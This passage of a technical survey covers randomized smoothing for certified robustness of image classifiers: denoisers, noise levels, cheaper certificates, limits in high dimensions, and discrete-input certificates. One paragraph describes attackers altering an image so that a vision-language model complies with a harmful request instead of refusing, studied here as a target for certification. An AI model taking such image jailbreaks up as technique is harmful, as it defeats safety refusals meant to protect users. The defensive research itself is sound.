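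Cohen and colleagues' remedy, taken from Lecuyer and colleagues, is to add fresh Gaussian noise with the same σ to the training images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes several later methods that change what the network learns from the noise. SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples made for the smoothed classifier, MACER trains directly for a large certified radius, and Consistency trains the network to give the same output on different noisy copies of an image.

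One can also leave the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser in front of it. The theorem still applies because the base classifier f can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. The best denoisers are diffusion models, image generators that learn to estimate the noise in a picture and subtract it. They normally remove noise over many small steps, but here a single step is enough, taken at the point in the model's schedule where the noise level matches σ.

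The denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the error in the noise estimate, so it differs more from the original as σ grows. To make the classifier robust to this difference, Hedayatnia and colleagues search for the noise that makes the denoised image hardest to classify, then train the classifier on the resulting images.

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, merge the denoiser and the classifier into one network. The network first learns to give the same image similar internal representations at two neighbouring noise levels, while keeping different images apart. A second training stage adds the class labels. Because the finished network classifies a noisy image in a single run, it took 6 seconds with 10,000 samples per image, compared with 3 minutes 52 seconds for a denoiser followed by a classifier.

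### Noise level and certified accuracy

Raising σ increases the radius for a given p_A, but the added noise also hides more of the image, which lowers p_A. A small σ therefore gives high accuracy at small radii but cannot certify any image beyond its maximum radius, while a large σ can certify larger radii but misclassifies more images.

This pattern appears in the 2019 ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, who certified 500 test images with ResNet-50, a standard image network, taking 110 seconds per image.

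| Radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy at that σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 1 | 19% | 44% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

(The paper's summary gives σ = 0.5 for radius 2, which must be a slip, because the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.5 with 100,000 samples is 1.9.) These accuracies are better than they look, because guessing would score 0.1% and no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet images.

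Two sets of results from 2025 show that accuracy has risen. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) ran a diffusion denoiser with 552 million parameters in front of a classifier with 305 million, using 10,000 samples. Lei and colleagues used 100,000 samples for the largest version of their single network.

| Radius | Noise training, 2019 | Denoiser, σ = 0.5 | Denoiser, σ = 1 | Single network, 2025 |
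|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 74.4% | 56.0% | 77.4% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 47.8% | 64.0% |
| 1 | 37% | 52.4% | 37.4% | 51.2% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 34.8% | 29.4% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 19% | 0% | 24.0% | 32.6% |

The columns for 2019 and for the single network show the best noise level at each radius. The zero in the denoiser column is again due to the sampling ceiling, which is a radius of 1.6 for σ = 0.5 and 10,000 samples.

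Lei and colleagues report that their single network beats the denoising approach by 5.3 percentage points on average, but they used a smaller classifier behind the denoiser than Sun and colleagues did. Against the larger classifier, the single network has no advantage at radii 0.5 and 1. The differences there are about one point, which is less than the standard error of about two points for a figure near 50% on the 500 images that Lei and colleagues certified. The single network is clearly ahead at radii 1.5 and 2, although some of its lead may come from using ten times as many samples. The denoiser could probably do better than its 64.4% at radius 0.5, since Sun and colleagues didn't try σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, the noise level at which Cohen and colleagues did best at that radius.

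On CIFAR-10, training on noisy images gave a certified accuracy of 43% at radius 0.5 and 22% at radius 1 in 2019, and Lei and colleagues reached 61.4% and 39.2%. Lin and colleagues list 78.4% at radius 0.5 for a method called UCAN, but that figure isn't directly comparable because UCAN uses asymmetric noise, which the formula here doesn't cover.

Sun and colleagues propose choosing σ separately for each input. One smoothed classifier picks the noise level from a short list, and another classifies the image at that level. Each has a certified radius, and within the smaller of the two, neither the noise level nor the class can change, so the ordinary theorem applies there. Either certificate can fail, so each is allowed a failure probability of α/2. On ImageNet, this method gave a certified accuracy of 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1 and 17.0% at 2. At each of these radii, some fixed σ in the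 table above does better, but no single fixed σ does well at all three. On CIFAR-10, the extra classifier raised the time per image from 14 to 23 seconds.

Networks that need no sampling still have lower certified accuracy than smoothed ones. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* lists a certified accuracy of 41.2% for the largest *LipNeXt* model, which has two billion parameters and needs one run per image. A smoothed ResNet-50 reached 56.1% at the same radius, with 2,000 runs per image.

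### Cheaper certificates

The simplest way to save time is to take fewer samples and accept a smaller radius. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, worked out how much smaller. They replaced the Clopper–Pearson bound with its normal approximation and Φ⁻¹ with a simple power formula, then averaged over inputs, assuming that nearly all have a p_A above 0.7. The average radius from n samples, as a share of what unlimited samples would give, comes out at about

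1 − 1.64z/√n,

where z is 3.29 for α = 0.001. This is 46% for 100 samples, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000.

The law was tested on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. An attacker can alter the image that accompanies a harmful request so that the model complies instead of refusing. A second language model turned each free-text answer into a vote by judging it harmful or harmless. With 100 noisy images per request, the average radius was about half that with 10,000, as the law predicts. Certification on four GPUs took 2.8 seconds with 100 images and 38 seconds with 1,000. The text of the request stayed fixed, so the certificates cover only changes to the image.

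Taking fewer samples doesn't weaken the guarantee, because CERTIFY computes its bound for whatever n it uses. The law is approximate, but it is used only to choose n in advance. The judge's mistakes are a bigger concern. Seferis and colleagues prove that they can't invalidate the radius as long as the judge errs less than half of the time, but the proof assumes that it errs equally often in both directions. If a judge recognises every harmless answer but also passes 40% of the harmful ones, and only 40% of the answers are harmless, it will label 64% of them harmless. The procedure will then certify a harmless majority that doesn't exist, although the certificate will still hold for the judge's verdicts.

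Confidence sequences also save time while keeping the guarantee. They are bounds that remain valid however often one checks them, so sampling can stop early. In tests by Lin and colleagues, a method by Voráček that uses such bounds cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds, with almost the same certified accuracy.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* goes further by giving up the guarantee for individual inputs. It replaces the full certificate with a cheap proxy, which adds noise to the input once and approves it if the classifier's score for the predicted class is above a threshold. To set the threshold, one runs the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled calibration inputs and counts false approvals, meaning inputs that the proxy approves but the full certificate rejects. To keep the error rate under attack below 5%, the threshold must satisfy

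(1 + false approvals)/(m + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ),

where m is the number of calibration inputs and r is the radius. The right-hand side is the familiar worst-case Gaussian vote, applied here to the error rate.

At σ = 0.5, the permitted rate is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14, but only 0.4% for 0.5 and 0.08% for 0.75. With 500 calibration inputs, the left-hand side can't go below 0.2%, so the method can't certify anything at 0.75. The results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 follow the same trend:

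| Radius | Full certificate | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% |

The full certificate takes 2,000 runs of the network per image. The proxy takes 51, with 50 used to determine the class and one to decide whether to approve the input. Running the proxy first, and the full certificate only if the proxy rejects the input, approves as many inputs at radius 0.14 as the full certificate alone and takes an average of 829 runs.

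CERTIFY's failures depend on fresh noise, so each input has at most a 0.1% chance (α) of getting a false certificate. The proxy's 5% error rate is an average over inputs, and the rate for an unusual image or a rare class can be far higher. An attacker who is free to choose which image to alter can look for such cases. The average also holds only if future inputs, before any attack, resemble the calibration data. The paper recommends the method for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

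Lin and colleagues' method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, runs the network only once, on the clean image rather than on noisy copies, and computes how its internal features would respond to small changes. From this it derives an approximate Gaussian distribution for the class scores under noise, and converts that into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. It then draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, which takes little compute, and counts how often each class has the highest probability. The Clopper–Pearson bound and the radius formula are then applied as usual.

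The time per image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a credit-card-sized computer, it fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds with a small network. Lin and colleagues also report 81.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, compared with 41.4% for ordinary smoothing, although they did not train their network on noise.

These radii don't have the guarantee that CERTIFY gives. The Clopper–Pearson bound covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. Lin and colleagues bound this difference only when the noise barely changes the scores, and they don't subtract it from the radius. Their results suggest the difference is very large. On CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, counting real votes certifies 8.4% of images at radius 0, while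 the Dirichlet version certifies 85.4%. The real votes are direct samples of what the smoothed classifier does, so most of the extra certificates can't be true of it. A likely cause is the assumption that the network responds linearly to the noise. This is reasonable for tiny changes, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 28.

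## Limits of the Gaussian formula on continuous inputs

The formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives the largest ℓ2 radius that can be certified with Gaussian noise when the votes are the only information about f. But a different distance may describe the attacker better, and the defender can use other noise or learn more about f. The formula is weakest for ℓ∞ changes, where its radii shrink as images get larger.

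### From ℓ2 to ℓ∞

If an input has d values and a change alters none of them by more than ε, the squared ℓ2 length of the change is a sum of d terms of at most ε² each, so its ℓ2 length is at most ε√d. An ℓ2 radius of R therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. The ℓ2 radius alone can't guarantee a larger one, because shifting every value by ε produces a change of ℓ2 length exactly ε√d.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 protects against changing all of them at once by up to 1/√3,072, or about 0.018 each. That is about 4.6 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, the same radius protects against only 0.66 of a level, which is less than the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record.

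Researchers often study attacks that change every pixel value by up to 8 or 16 levels, as Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) note in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. Certifying robustness to changes of up to 8 levels on ImageNet requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples the certified radius can't exceed 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

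ℓ2 and ℓ∞ belong to a family of distances. The ℓp distance is the p-th root of the summed p-th powers of the differences, and ℓ∞ is its limit as p grows. For p above 2, one divides the ℓ2 radius by d^(1/2 − 1/p). For p = 1 there is no loss, because a change's ℓ2 length never exceeds its ℓ1 length.

### Why other noise doesn't remove the loss

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise would give similarly natural guarantees for other distances. In 2020, three groups proved, under different assumptions, that the dependence on d is unavoidable for p above 2. The best ℓp radius shrinks as d^(1/p − 1/2), as the converted Gaussian radius does.

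*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest argument. Suppose each of the d coordinates receives independent noise from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. The sum of the noise over all coordinates has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent draws partly cancel, whereas an attacker who adds ε to every coordinate shifts the sum by εd.

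Now take a base classifier that looks only at the sum of the input's values. With x placed at the origin, it returns "panda" when the sum is below a threshold s and "gibbon" otherwise, and we choose s so that the panda vote at x is p_A. The attack flips the vote once εd exceeds s. Chebyshev's inequality limits how much probability any distribution can have far from its mean, and here it gives

1 − p_A ≤ dσ²/2s², so s ≤ σ√d / √(2(1 − p_A)).

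Dividing by d gives the limit for ℓ∞. No certificate that holds for every f can exceed

σ / √(2d(1 − p_A)).

For other values of p, the attack has ℓp length εd^(1/p), so the limit is d^(1/p) times as large.

At p_A = 0.9 the ℓ∞ limit is 2.24σ/√d, while Gaussian noise achieves 1.28σ/√d, so no other noise of this kind with the same σ can certify a radius more than 1.75 times as large. Chebyshev's inequality becomes loose as p_A approaches 1, but Kumar and colleagues prove a sharper limit for a family of distributions that includes Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise. For votes above 99%, this limit is less than four times the Gaussian radius.

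This argument assumes that the noise is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, with a fixed σ. It also assumes that the certificate uses only the votes and must hold for every f, including one that just adds up pixels.

Blum and colleagues drop the assumptions about the noise. They suppose that smoothing certifies an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every f whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than Δ. No event's probability under the noise can then change by more than Δ when the noise shifts by a vector inside the ℓ∞ ball, since otherwise some base classifier could exploit the difference. This forces the noise to be wide in the direction of the shift. The ball contains at least d/2 perpendicular shifts of length ε√d, and adding up the noise in all these directions gives an average variance per coordinate of at least

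ε²d(1 − Δ) / 800Δ².

The noise variance has to grow in proportion to d, but pixel values have a fixed range, so in a large enough image the noise obscures the content. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing the Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d is almost optimal for ℓ∞.

The theorem establishes the growth rate but gives only a weak bound for images of a given size. To certify changes of up to 8 brightness levels per value on ImageNet with a vote of 75% to 25%, it requires a typical noise level of at least 0.61 per value. Gaussian noise needs a σ of 18, about thirty times as much.

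Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, allow the noise to differ from input to input. Very wide noise would make the vote almost constant and trivially robust, so they add a mild accuracy requirement that, for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier must have votes that differ by a fixed amount. For two classes and votes up to a fixed margin above one half, the ℓp radius is at most a constant times d^(1/p − 1/2) for p above 2, and at most a constant for p up to 2. So ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii can't grow with the size of the image either.

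Yang and colleagues name two possible ways around their theorem. One is to collect more information about f than its votes. The other is to find a scheme designed for many classes. Current schemes bound each of the top two classes separately, so the same limit applies to them.

*Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) reaches a narrower negative result. It matches the noise to each p and bounds the radius with the KL divergence, which is the Rényi divergence of order 1. The certified radius shrinks to zero as p grows. This limit applies to the paper's certificate, which also requires guarantees for distances with smaller p, so a better certificate could still exist. A moderately large p cannot replace ℓ∞ either, because on ImageNet the ℓp ball fills 99% of the ℓ∞ ball's volume only when p is about 1.35 million.

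A later theorem limits the ℓ2 radius, but for Gaussian noise with a fixed σ this limit does not shrink as the dimension d grows. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes the theorem, a 2021 result by Wu and colleagues for any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. Under this theorem, the ℓ2 radius is less than 5/√d times the radius of a ball that contains the noise with probability about p_A. Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d, so √d cancels and the limit is about 5σ for an image of any size. The ℓ2 radius has to shrink only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as d grows.

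Another response is to reduce d. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) applies the noise in a low-dimensional space that leaves out statistically unimportant features of the data. The Gaussian formula still holds there, and a change confined to the discarded features has no effect, however large it is. The guarantee therefore covers many more changes than an ℓ2 ball does, but it does not necessarily improve the ℓ∞ radius. Overall brightness is an important feature of photographs, so a projection would probably keep it, and shifting every pixel equally would remain as effective an attack as before.

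### Uniform and Laplace noise

For ℓ1 changes, replacing Gaussian noise does help. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) add independent noise to each coordinate, drawn uniformly from [−γ, γ]. The noisy copies of x fill a box of side 2γ centred on x, and those of x + δ fill the same box shifted by δ. The likelihood ratio is 0 where there is only the first box, 1 where the boxes overlap, and infinite where there is only the second.

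Let q be the share of the first box that lies outside the overlap. The worst classifier returns "panda" throughout that part, because samples from x + δ never land there. The remaining p_A − q of its panda vote must come from the overlap, where each sample is equally probable from either input. It returns "gibbon" in the rest of the second box, so the lowest possible panda vote at x + δ is p_A − q.

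We now need the largest q for a change of ℓ1 length r. A change of |δᵢ| in coordinate i leaves a fraction 1 − |δᵢ|/2γ of that side in the overlap, and the overlap's share of the box is the product of these fractions. With γ = 1, a change of 0.8 in one coordinate leaves an overlap of 0.6, while two changes of 0.4 leave 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Putting the whole change into one coordinate always leaves the smallest overlap, so q is at most r/2γ. The vote stays above one half as long as p_A − r/2γ > ½, which gives

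r < γ(2p_A − 1).

A radius can have a closed form even when the likelihood ratio takes only a few values. Here the formula exists because the overlap of two boxes is a simple function of the change to the input.

Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/b), where ‖z‖₁ is the ℓ1 length of the noise and b sets its scale. Its ℓ1 radius, which *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) rederives as a special case of a general bound, is

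−b·log(2(1 − p_A)).

Yang and colleagues show that the Gaussian, Laplace and uniform formulas are all cases of R = F⁻¹(p_A), where F(t) is the probability that the noise in one coordinate is at most t. The formula is tight for ℓ1 whenever the noise coordinates are independent and share a symmetric, log-concave density.

We can see this by changing the coordinates one at a time. When only one coordinate changes, the likelihood ratio depends only on that coordinate and never decreases along it, so the worst classifier is again a half-space. A step of length t then lowers F⁻¹ of the vote by at most t. The step lengths add up to the ℓ1 length of the whole change, so the change must have ℓ1 length at least F⁻¹(p_A) to reach a tie, where F⁻¹(½) = 0.

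With all three kinds of noise scaled to the same standard deviation σ, the ℓ1 radii in multiples of σ are:

| p_A | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| 0.999 | 1.73 | 3.09 | 4.39 |

The uniform radius can never exceed γ, or 1.73σ, so Lee and colleagues considered it inadequate. But uniform noise clearly did best in tests by Yang and colleagues. The table gives certified accuracy for ℓ1 changes, using the best noise level at each radius.

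| ℓ1 radius | ImageNet, Laplace | ImageNet, uniform | CIFAR-10, Laplace | CIFAR-10, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 55% | 61% | 70% |
| 1 | 40% | 49% | 39% | 59% |
| 2 | 26% | 42% | 16% | 43% |
| 4 | 14% | 25% | 3% | 18% |

A likely reason is that many images get only a modest majority, and uniform noise gives the largest radius for such majorities. Yang and colleagues prove that for votes just above one half, the best noise for ℓ1 has a density that is constant on the surfaces of cubes, as uniform noise does. For ℓ2, the best noise has a density that is constant on spheres, and none of the other spherical distributions they tried did better than Gaussian noise.

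Uniform noise is a poor choice for other distances. Kumar and colleagues show that its ℓ2 radius is below 2γ/√d and its ℓ∞ radius below 2γ/d, even for a unanimous vote. Lee and colleagues give the exact ℓ∞ radius, 2γ − 2γ(1.5 − p_A)^(1/d). On a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, this radius is 0.07 of a brightness level, compared with 2.9 levels for Gaussian noise.

Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, obtain the same kind of formula without adding noise to the pixels. They draw a random threshold for each pixel, uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least 0.5. A threshold below 1 splits the range from 0 to 1 in two, and they replace the pixel's value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. With a threshold of 0.5, a pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.25 and a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.75. If the threshold is 1 or more, the pixel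 becomes 0.5 whatever its original value.

A change to a pixel affects the noisy image only if the threshold falls between the old and new values, which has probability |δᵢ|/2λ. Adding these probabilities shows that the two noisy images differ with probability at most ‖δ‖₁/2λ, so no class's vote can change by more than that. The ℓ1 radius is therefore λ(p_A − p_B), which for two classes is λ(2p_A − 1).

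This proof doesn't require the thresholds to be independent, so a single random number can determine all of them. Pixels in an image file have only 256 levels, which leaves 510 distinguishable cases when λ = 1. The defender can run f on every case and count the votes, with no sampling error or failure probability α. Levine and Feizi report substantially larger certified radii than uniform noise gives.

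### Measuring a second vote

The radius from the Gaussian formula must hold even if the classifier is a half-space with the observed p_A. The double-sampling method of Li and colleagues takes a second vote, for example on noisy copies confined to a ball around x, and this vote can rule out the half-space classifier.

Suppose the ball contains half the noise. In high dimensions, a half-space that contains 90% of the noise overall also contains about 90% of the noise inside the ball. If f returns "panda" on every sample in the ball, it can't be that half-space classifier. The worst classifier that fits both votes lowers the probability of "panda" at x + δ by less, so the certified radius is larger.

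The Neyman–Pearson lemma handles one known vote. With two, the worst classifier compares one density with a weighted sum of two others, and there is no formula for the radius. Instead, a program searches for weights that reproduce both votes, computes the lowest possible vote at x + δ by numerical integration, and repeats this for different distances until it finds the radius. It subtracts the largest possible integration error so that the radius is still guaranteed.

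Li and colleagues prove an ℓ2 radius of at least 0.02σ√d for sufficiently large d, assuming that f returns the correct class on essentially every point in a ball that holds a fixed share of the Gaussian noise. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ, which no longer shrinks as the image gets larger. At σ = 0.5, this radius is about 2.6 brightness levels. The result doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because those apply to certificates that use only the votes under one noise distribution.

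The result also requires smoothing noise whose length varies widely from sample to sample, whereas almost all Gaussian noise vectors have a length close to σ√d. Li and colleagues prove that no certification method can reach the √d rate without noise of this kind.

Sampling removes much of the advantage. Even if all the samples in the ball agree, they show only that the second vote is close to 1. In simulations, this small uncertainty quickly suppressed the growth with d. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet for a network trained on noisy images. Both columns use the modified noise and 100,000 samples, which the double-sampling method splits equally between the two votes.

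| ℓ2 radius | One vote | Two votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 48.4% |
| 1 | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 18.7% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 5.7% |

Ordinary Gaussian smoothing with the strongest training methods still did as well or slightly better. Li and colleagues suggest that training designed for their certificate could change this, since existing methods train networks for the standard one. The second vote gets around the dimension results in theory, but so far it has gained only a few percentage points in practice.

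### Discarding some of the noisy copies

A defender can also discard noisy copies that fail a test, such as those on which f has low confidence, and count votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines when the Gaussian formula still holds after this filtering. Its feasible set consists of the noisy copies that pass the test, and doesn't restrict which inputs an attacker may choose. Other methods do use known limits on the inputs, such as the fixed range of pixel values.

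Filtering can make a vote look much stronger than it is. If the filter rejects nine out of ten noisy copies and the classifier labels 90% of the rest "panda", only 9% of all noisy copies pass and are labeled "panda". The Gaussian proof bounds how fast this 9% can change as the input changes, but it doesn't directly bound the change in the 90%, because the share of copies that pass can change too.

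Khilji and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with σ = 1. The test keeps only noisy copies below −1, where f returns "panda", or above 1, where it returns "gibbon". At x = −0.1, f returns "panda" for 57.6% of the copies kept, so σΦ⁻¹(p_A) gives a radius of 0.19. But the majority vote changes at 0, which is 0.1 away, so the certificate is false.

If the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the formula is valid for the filtered votes. The box of permitted pixel values is such a set. For other sets the filtered votes alone can't guarantee any positive radius. A valid formula uses the shares of all noisy copies that both pass the test and receive each label. Calling these shares s_A for the winner and s_B for the runner-up, the radius is

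(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B)).

In the example, s_A is 18.4% and s_B is 13.6%, which gives a radius of exactly 0.1. The formula is the original one with different probabilities, and it is tight given only these two shares.

Some non-convex sets allow a larger radius. A version of the 2018 Rényi bound applies to the filtered votes if one can prove that the noisy copies that pass the filter are never too spread out, however the input moves. This bound isn't in closed form, because finding the best radius requires a search over the order of the divergence. Khilji and colleagues compared the certificates on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for CIFAR-10, using a filter that keeps two parallel bands of the input space. The table shows the number of images certified with the correct label.

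| Certificate | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing, no filter | 948 | 529 |
| Filter, Rényi bound | 892 | 381 |
| Filter, formula with s_A and s_B | 725 | 0 |

Filtering lowered certified accuracy in this test, and the dimension results still apply to it. Keeping only some of the noisy copies amounts to using a different noise distribution for each input, which the theorem of Yang and colleagues covers.

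Released software has used the formula in this invalid way. AuditVotes keeps only noisy images on which the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.9 and applies the Gaussian formula to the remaining votes. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, this reports a certified accuracy of 60.1% at radius 0.5. The valid calculation for the same filtered classifier gives 32.0%, and smoothing without a filter gives 39.2%. Khilji and colleagues chose 128 images before running the model and searched for failures on them. For 12 images, they confirmed that the answer changed inside the radius the invalid calculation had certified.

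## Certificates for discrete inputs: computing region by region

Gaussian noise suits numerical inputs, where nearby values mean similar things, but not words, categories or network connections. A language model stores each token (a word or word fragment) as a position in its vocabulary list. Adding 0.4 to token number 512 gives a position that belongs to no token, and token 513 may have nothing to do with token 512. In a graph, such as a social network, an edge between two nodes either exists or doesn't. An attacker swaps words or adds false edges, so the natural distance is ℓ0, the number of entries that differ.

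### Gaussian noise on binary data

For lists of zeros and ones, a Gaussian radius can be converted into a number of bit flips. Flipping r bits changes r entries by 1 each, so the change has an ℓ2 length of √r, and a Gaussian radius of R covers every change of fewer than R² flips. However, covering many flips requires a lot of noise. With σ = 0.5 and a 99% vote, R is 1.16 and R² is 1.35, which covers a single flip. Since 100,000 samples can't certify a radius of more than 3.8σ, covering ten flips takes a σ of at least 0.83.

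Lee and colleagues show that much of this loss is avoidable. Suppose f first rounds each noisy entry to 0 or 1. With σ = 0.39, the noise carries an entry across the midpoint with probability 0.1, because Φ(0.5/0.39) is about 0.9. Adding Gaussian noise and then rounding is therefore the same as flipping each bit with that probability. The worst-case classifier in the Gaussian formula is a half-space, which depends on the exact noisy values that rounding discards. A certificate computed directly for the bit flips has to cover fewer classifiers, so it is never smaller than the Gaussian one.

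### Replacement noise and constant-ratio regions

Random flipping is the binary case of replacement noise, which independently keeps each entry with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with one of the other possible values, chosen uniformly at random.

The worst classifier is still the one from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which returns the winning class where the likelihood ratio is lowest. Under replacement noise, the ratio takes only a limited number of values, so many outcomes share each one. Lee and colleagues group these outcomes into constant-ratio regions. Inside a region, it doesn't matter which outcomes f labels "panda". Replacing f's answers there with their average leaves the panda vote unchanged at x, and also at the altered input, because the two votes differ by the same factor throughout the region. The search over all classifiers becomes a choice of one number per region,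 namely the share of it that f labels "panda". The lowest possible vote then takes three steps:

1. Compute each region's probability from x and from the altered input.
2. Starting with the lowest ratio, label whole regions "panda" until their probabilities from x add up to p_A, using only a fraction of the last one.
3. Add up what the same regions, and the same fraction, contribute at the altered input.

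Suppose the flip probability is 0.1 and p_A = 0.95. Only the bits that the attacker changed affect the ratio, so we can group the noisy copies by how many of those bits differ from their values in x.

| Attacker's changes | Changed bits that differ from x after noise | Probability from x | Probability from the altered input | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
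| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 1/81 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 81 |

For one change, the region with ratio 1/9 accounts for 0.9 of the 0.95 and contributes 0.10 at the altered input. The remaining 0.05 comes from the region with ratio 9 and contributes 0.45. The panda vote can't fall below 0.55, so the method certifies one change. For two changes, the first 0.81 contributes 0.01 and the remaining 0.14 contributes 0.14. The vote could fall to 0.15, so the method can't certify two changes.

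This calculation covers every possible choice of bits because the noise is symmetric across positions and values. The lowest vote therefore depends only on how many entries differ, just as it depended only on the length of the change under Gaussian noise. Lee and colleagues used this symmetry to check one standard pair of inputs for each r, and Delattre and colleagues later used it to avoid searching every possible altered text.

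### The knapsack problem

The knapsack problem is to fill a bag of limited capacity with items that give the best total value. Chen and colleagues treat each noisy outcome as an item whose weight is its probability from x and whose value is its probability from the altered input. The selected weights must add up to p_A, and the total value should be as small as possible. If items can be split, it is optimal to pack them in increasing order of value per unit of weight, by the same exchange argument that proved the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

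Taking part of an item means that f returns "panda" on that outcome only some of the time. A deterministic f has to take each outcome whole or leave it out, which turns the task into a 0–1 knapsack problem. This rules out some worst cases, so the certificate is at least as strong.

In the earlier example with four noisy samples, if p_A is at least 0.8, the fractional solution lets the vote fall to 0.45, so no certificate is possible. If outcomes can only be selected whole, the selection weighing at least 0.8 that gives the lowest vote is a, b and c, the three with the lowest ratios. The vote then falls only to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, so a deterministic f would be certifiably robust.

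In this version, the total weight must be "at least" p_A because a lower bound estimated from samples may not match the weight of any combination of whole outcomes. Chen and colleagues solve this version by dynamic programming, which records the best value for every total weight that the items can produce. Both the number of items and the number of totals can grow exponentially with the length of the input. Chen and colleagues use only the fractional version in their experiments.

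Using the fractional version instead of the 0–1 version loses little. Rounding the last fraction up to a whole outcome always gives a valid 0–1 selection, so the two answers differ by at most the probability of one outcome at the altered input. For a 28-by-28 binary image with a flip probability of 0.2, the most likely outcome has probability 0.8⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻⁷⁶. The 0–1 version can matter only for very short inputs.

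### A radius that moves in steps

One can also compute how large p_A must be for the lowest vote to reach one half. With one change and a flip probability of 0.1, the low-ratio region takes up 0.90 of p_A and contributes 0.10 to the vote. The remaining 0.40 of the vote comes from the high-ratio region and requires another 0.40/9 = 0.044 of p_A, so the threshold is 0.944. For two changes it is 0.994. The Gaussian column below uses the matching σ of 0.39.

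| Flipped bits | Vote needed, computed by region | Vote needed, Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.944 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 0.994 | 0.9999 |
| 3 | 0.9993 | 0.999995 |
| 4 | 0.99992 | 0.9999999 |

With 100,000 votes, the lower bound on p_A can be at most 0.99993, even if the votes are unanimous. At this noise level, the region-by-region calculation can therefore certify up to four flips, and the Gaussian formula up to two.

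The Gaussian radius grows smoothly with p_A, rising here from 0.62 to 0.96 as p_A goes from 0.945 to 0.993, while the discrete radius stays at one over that range and jumps to two just above 0.9938. Near a threshold, a small sampling error can lower the certified radius by a whole unit. If 99,400 of 100,000 votes agree, the raw share of 0.994 would be enough to certify two flips, but the Clopper–Pearson bound of about 0.9932 is enough for only one.

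The thresholds depend on the noise and the number of changes, but not on the input or the classifier. A defender can therefore compute them once, then certify each input by comparing its estimated p_A with the short list of thresholds.

### Counting the regions

Lee and colleagues define a region by two numbers, u and v. Each noisy outcome in the region differs from x at u positions and from the altered input at v positions. Let d be the number of entries, k the probability of keeping an entry and b the probability of replacing it with any particular other value. Each outcome in the region then has probability k^(d−u)·b^u from x and k^(d−v)·b^v from the altered input, so the ratio of the second probability to the first is (b/k)^(v−u).

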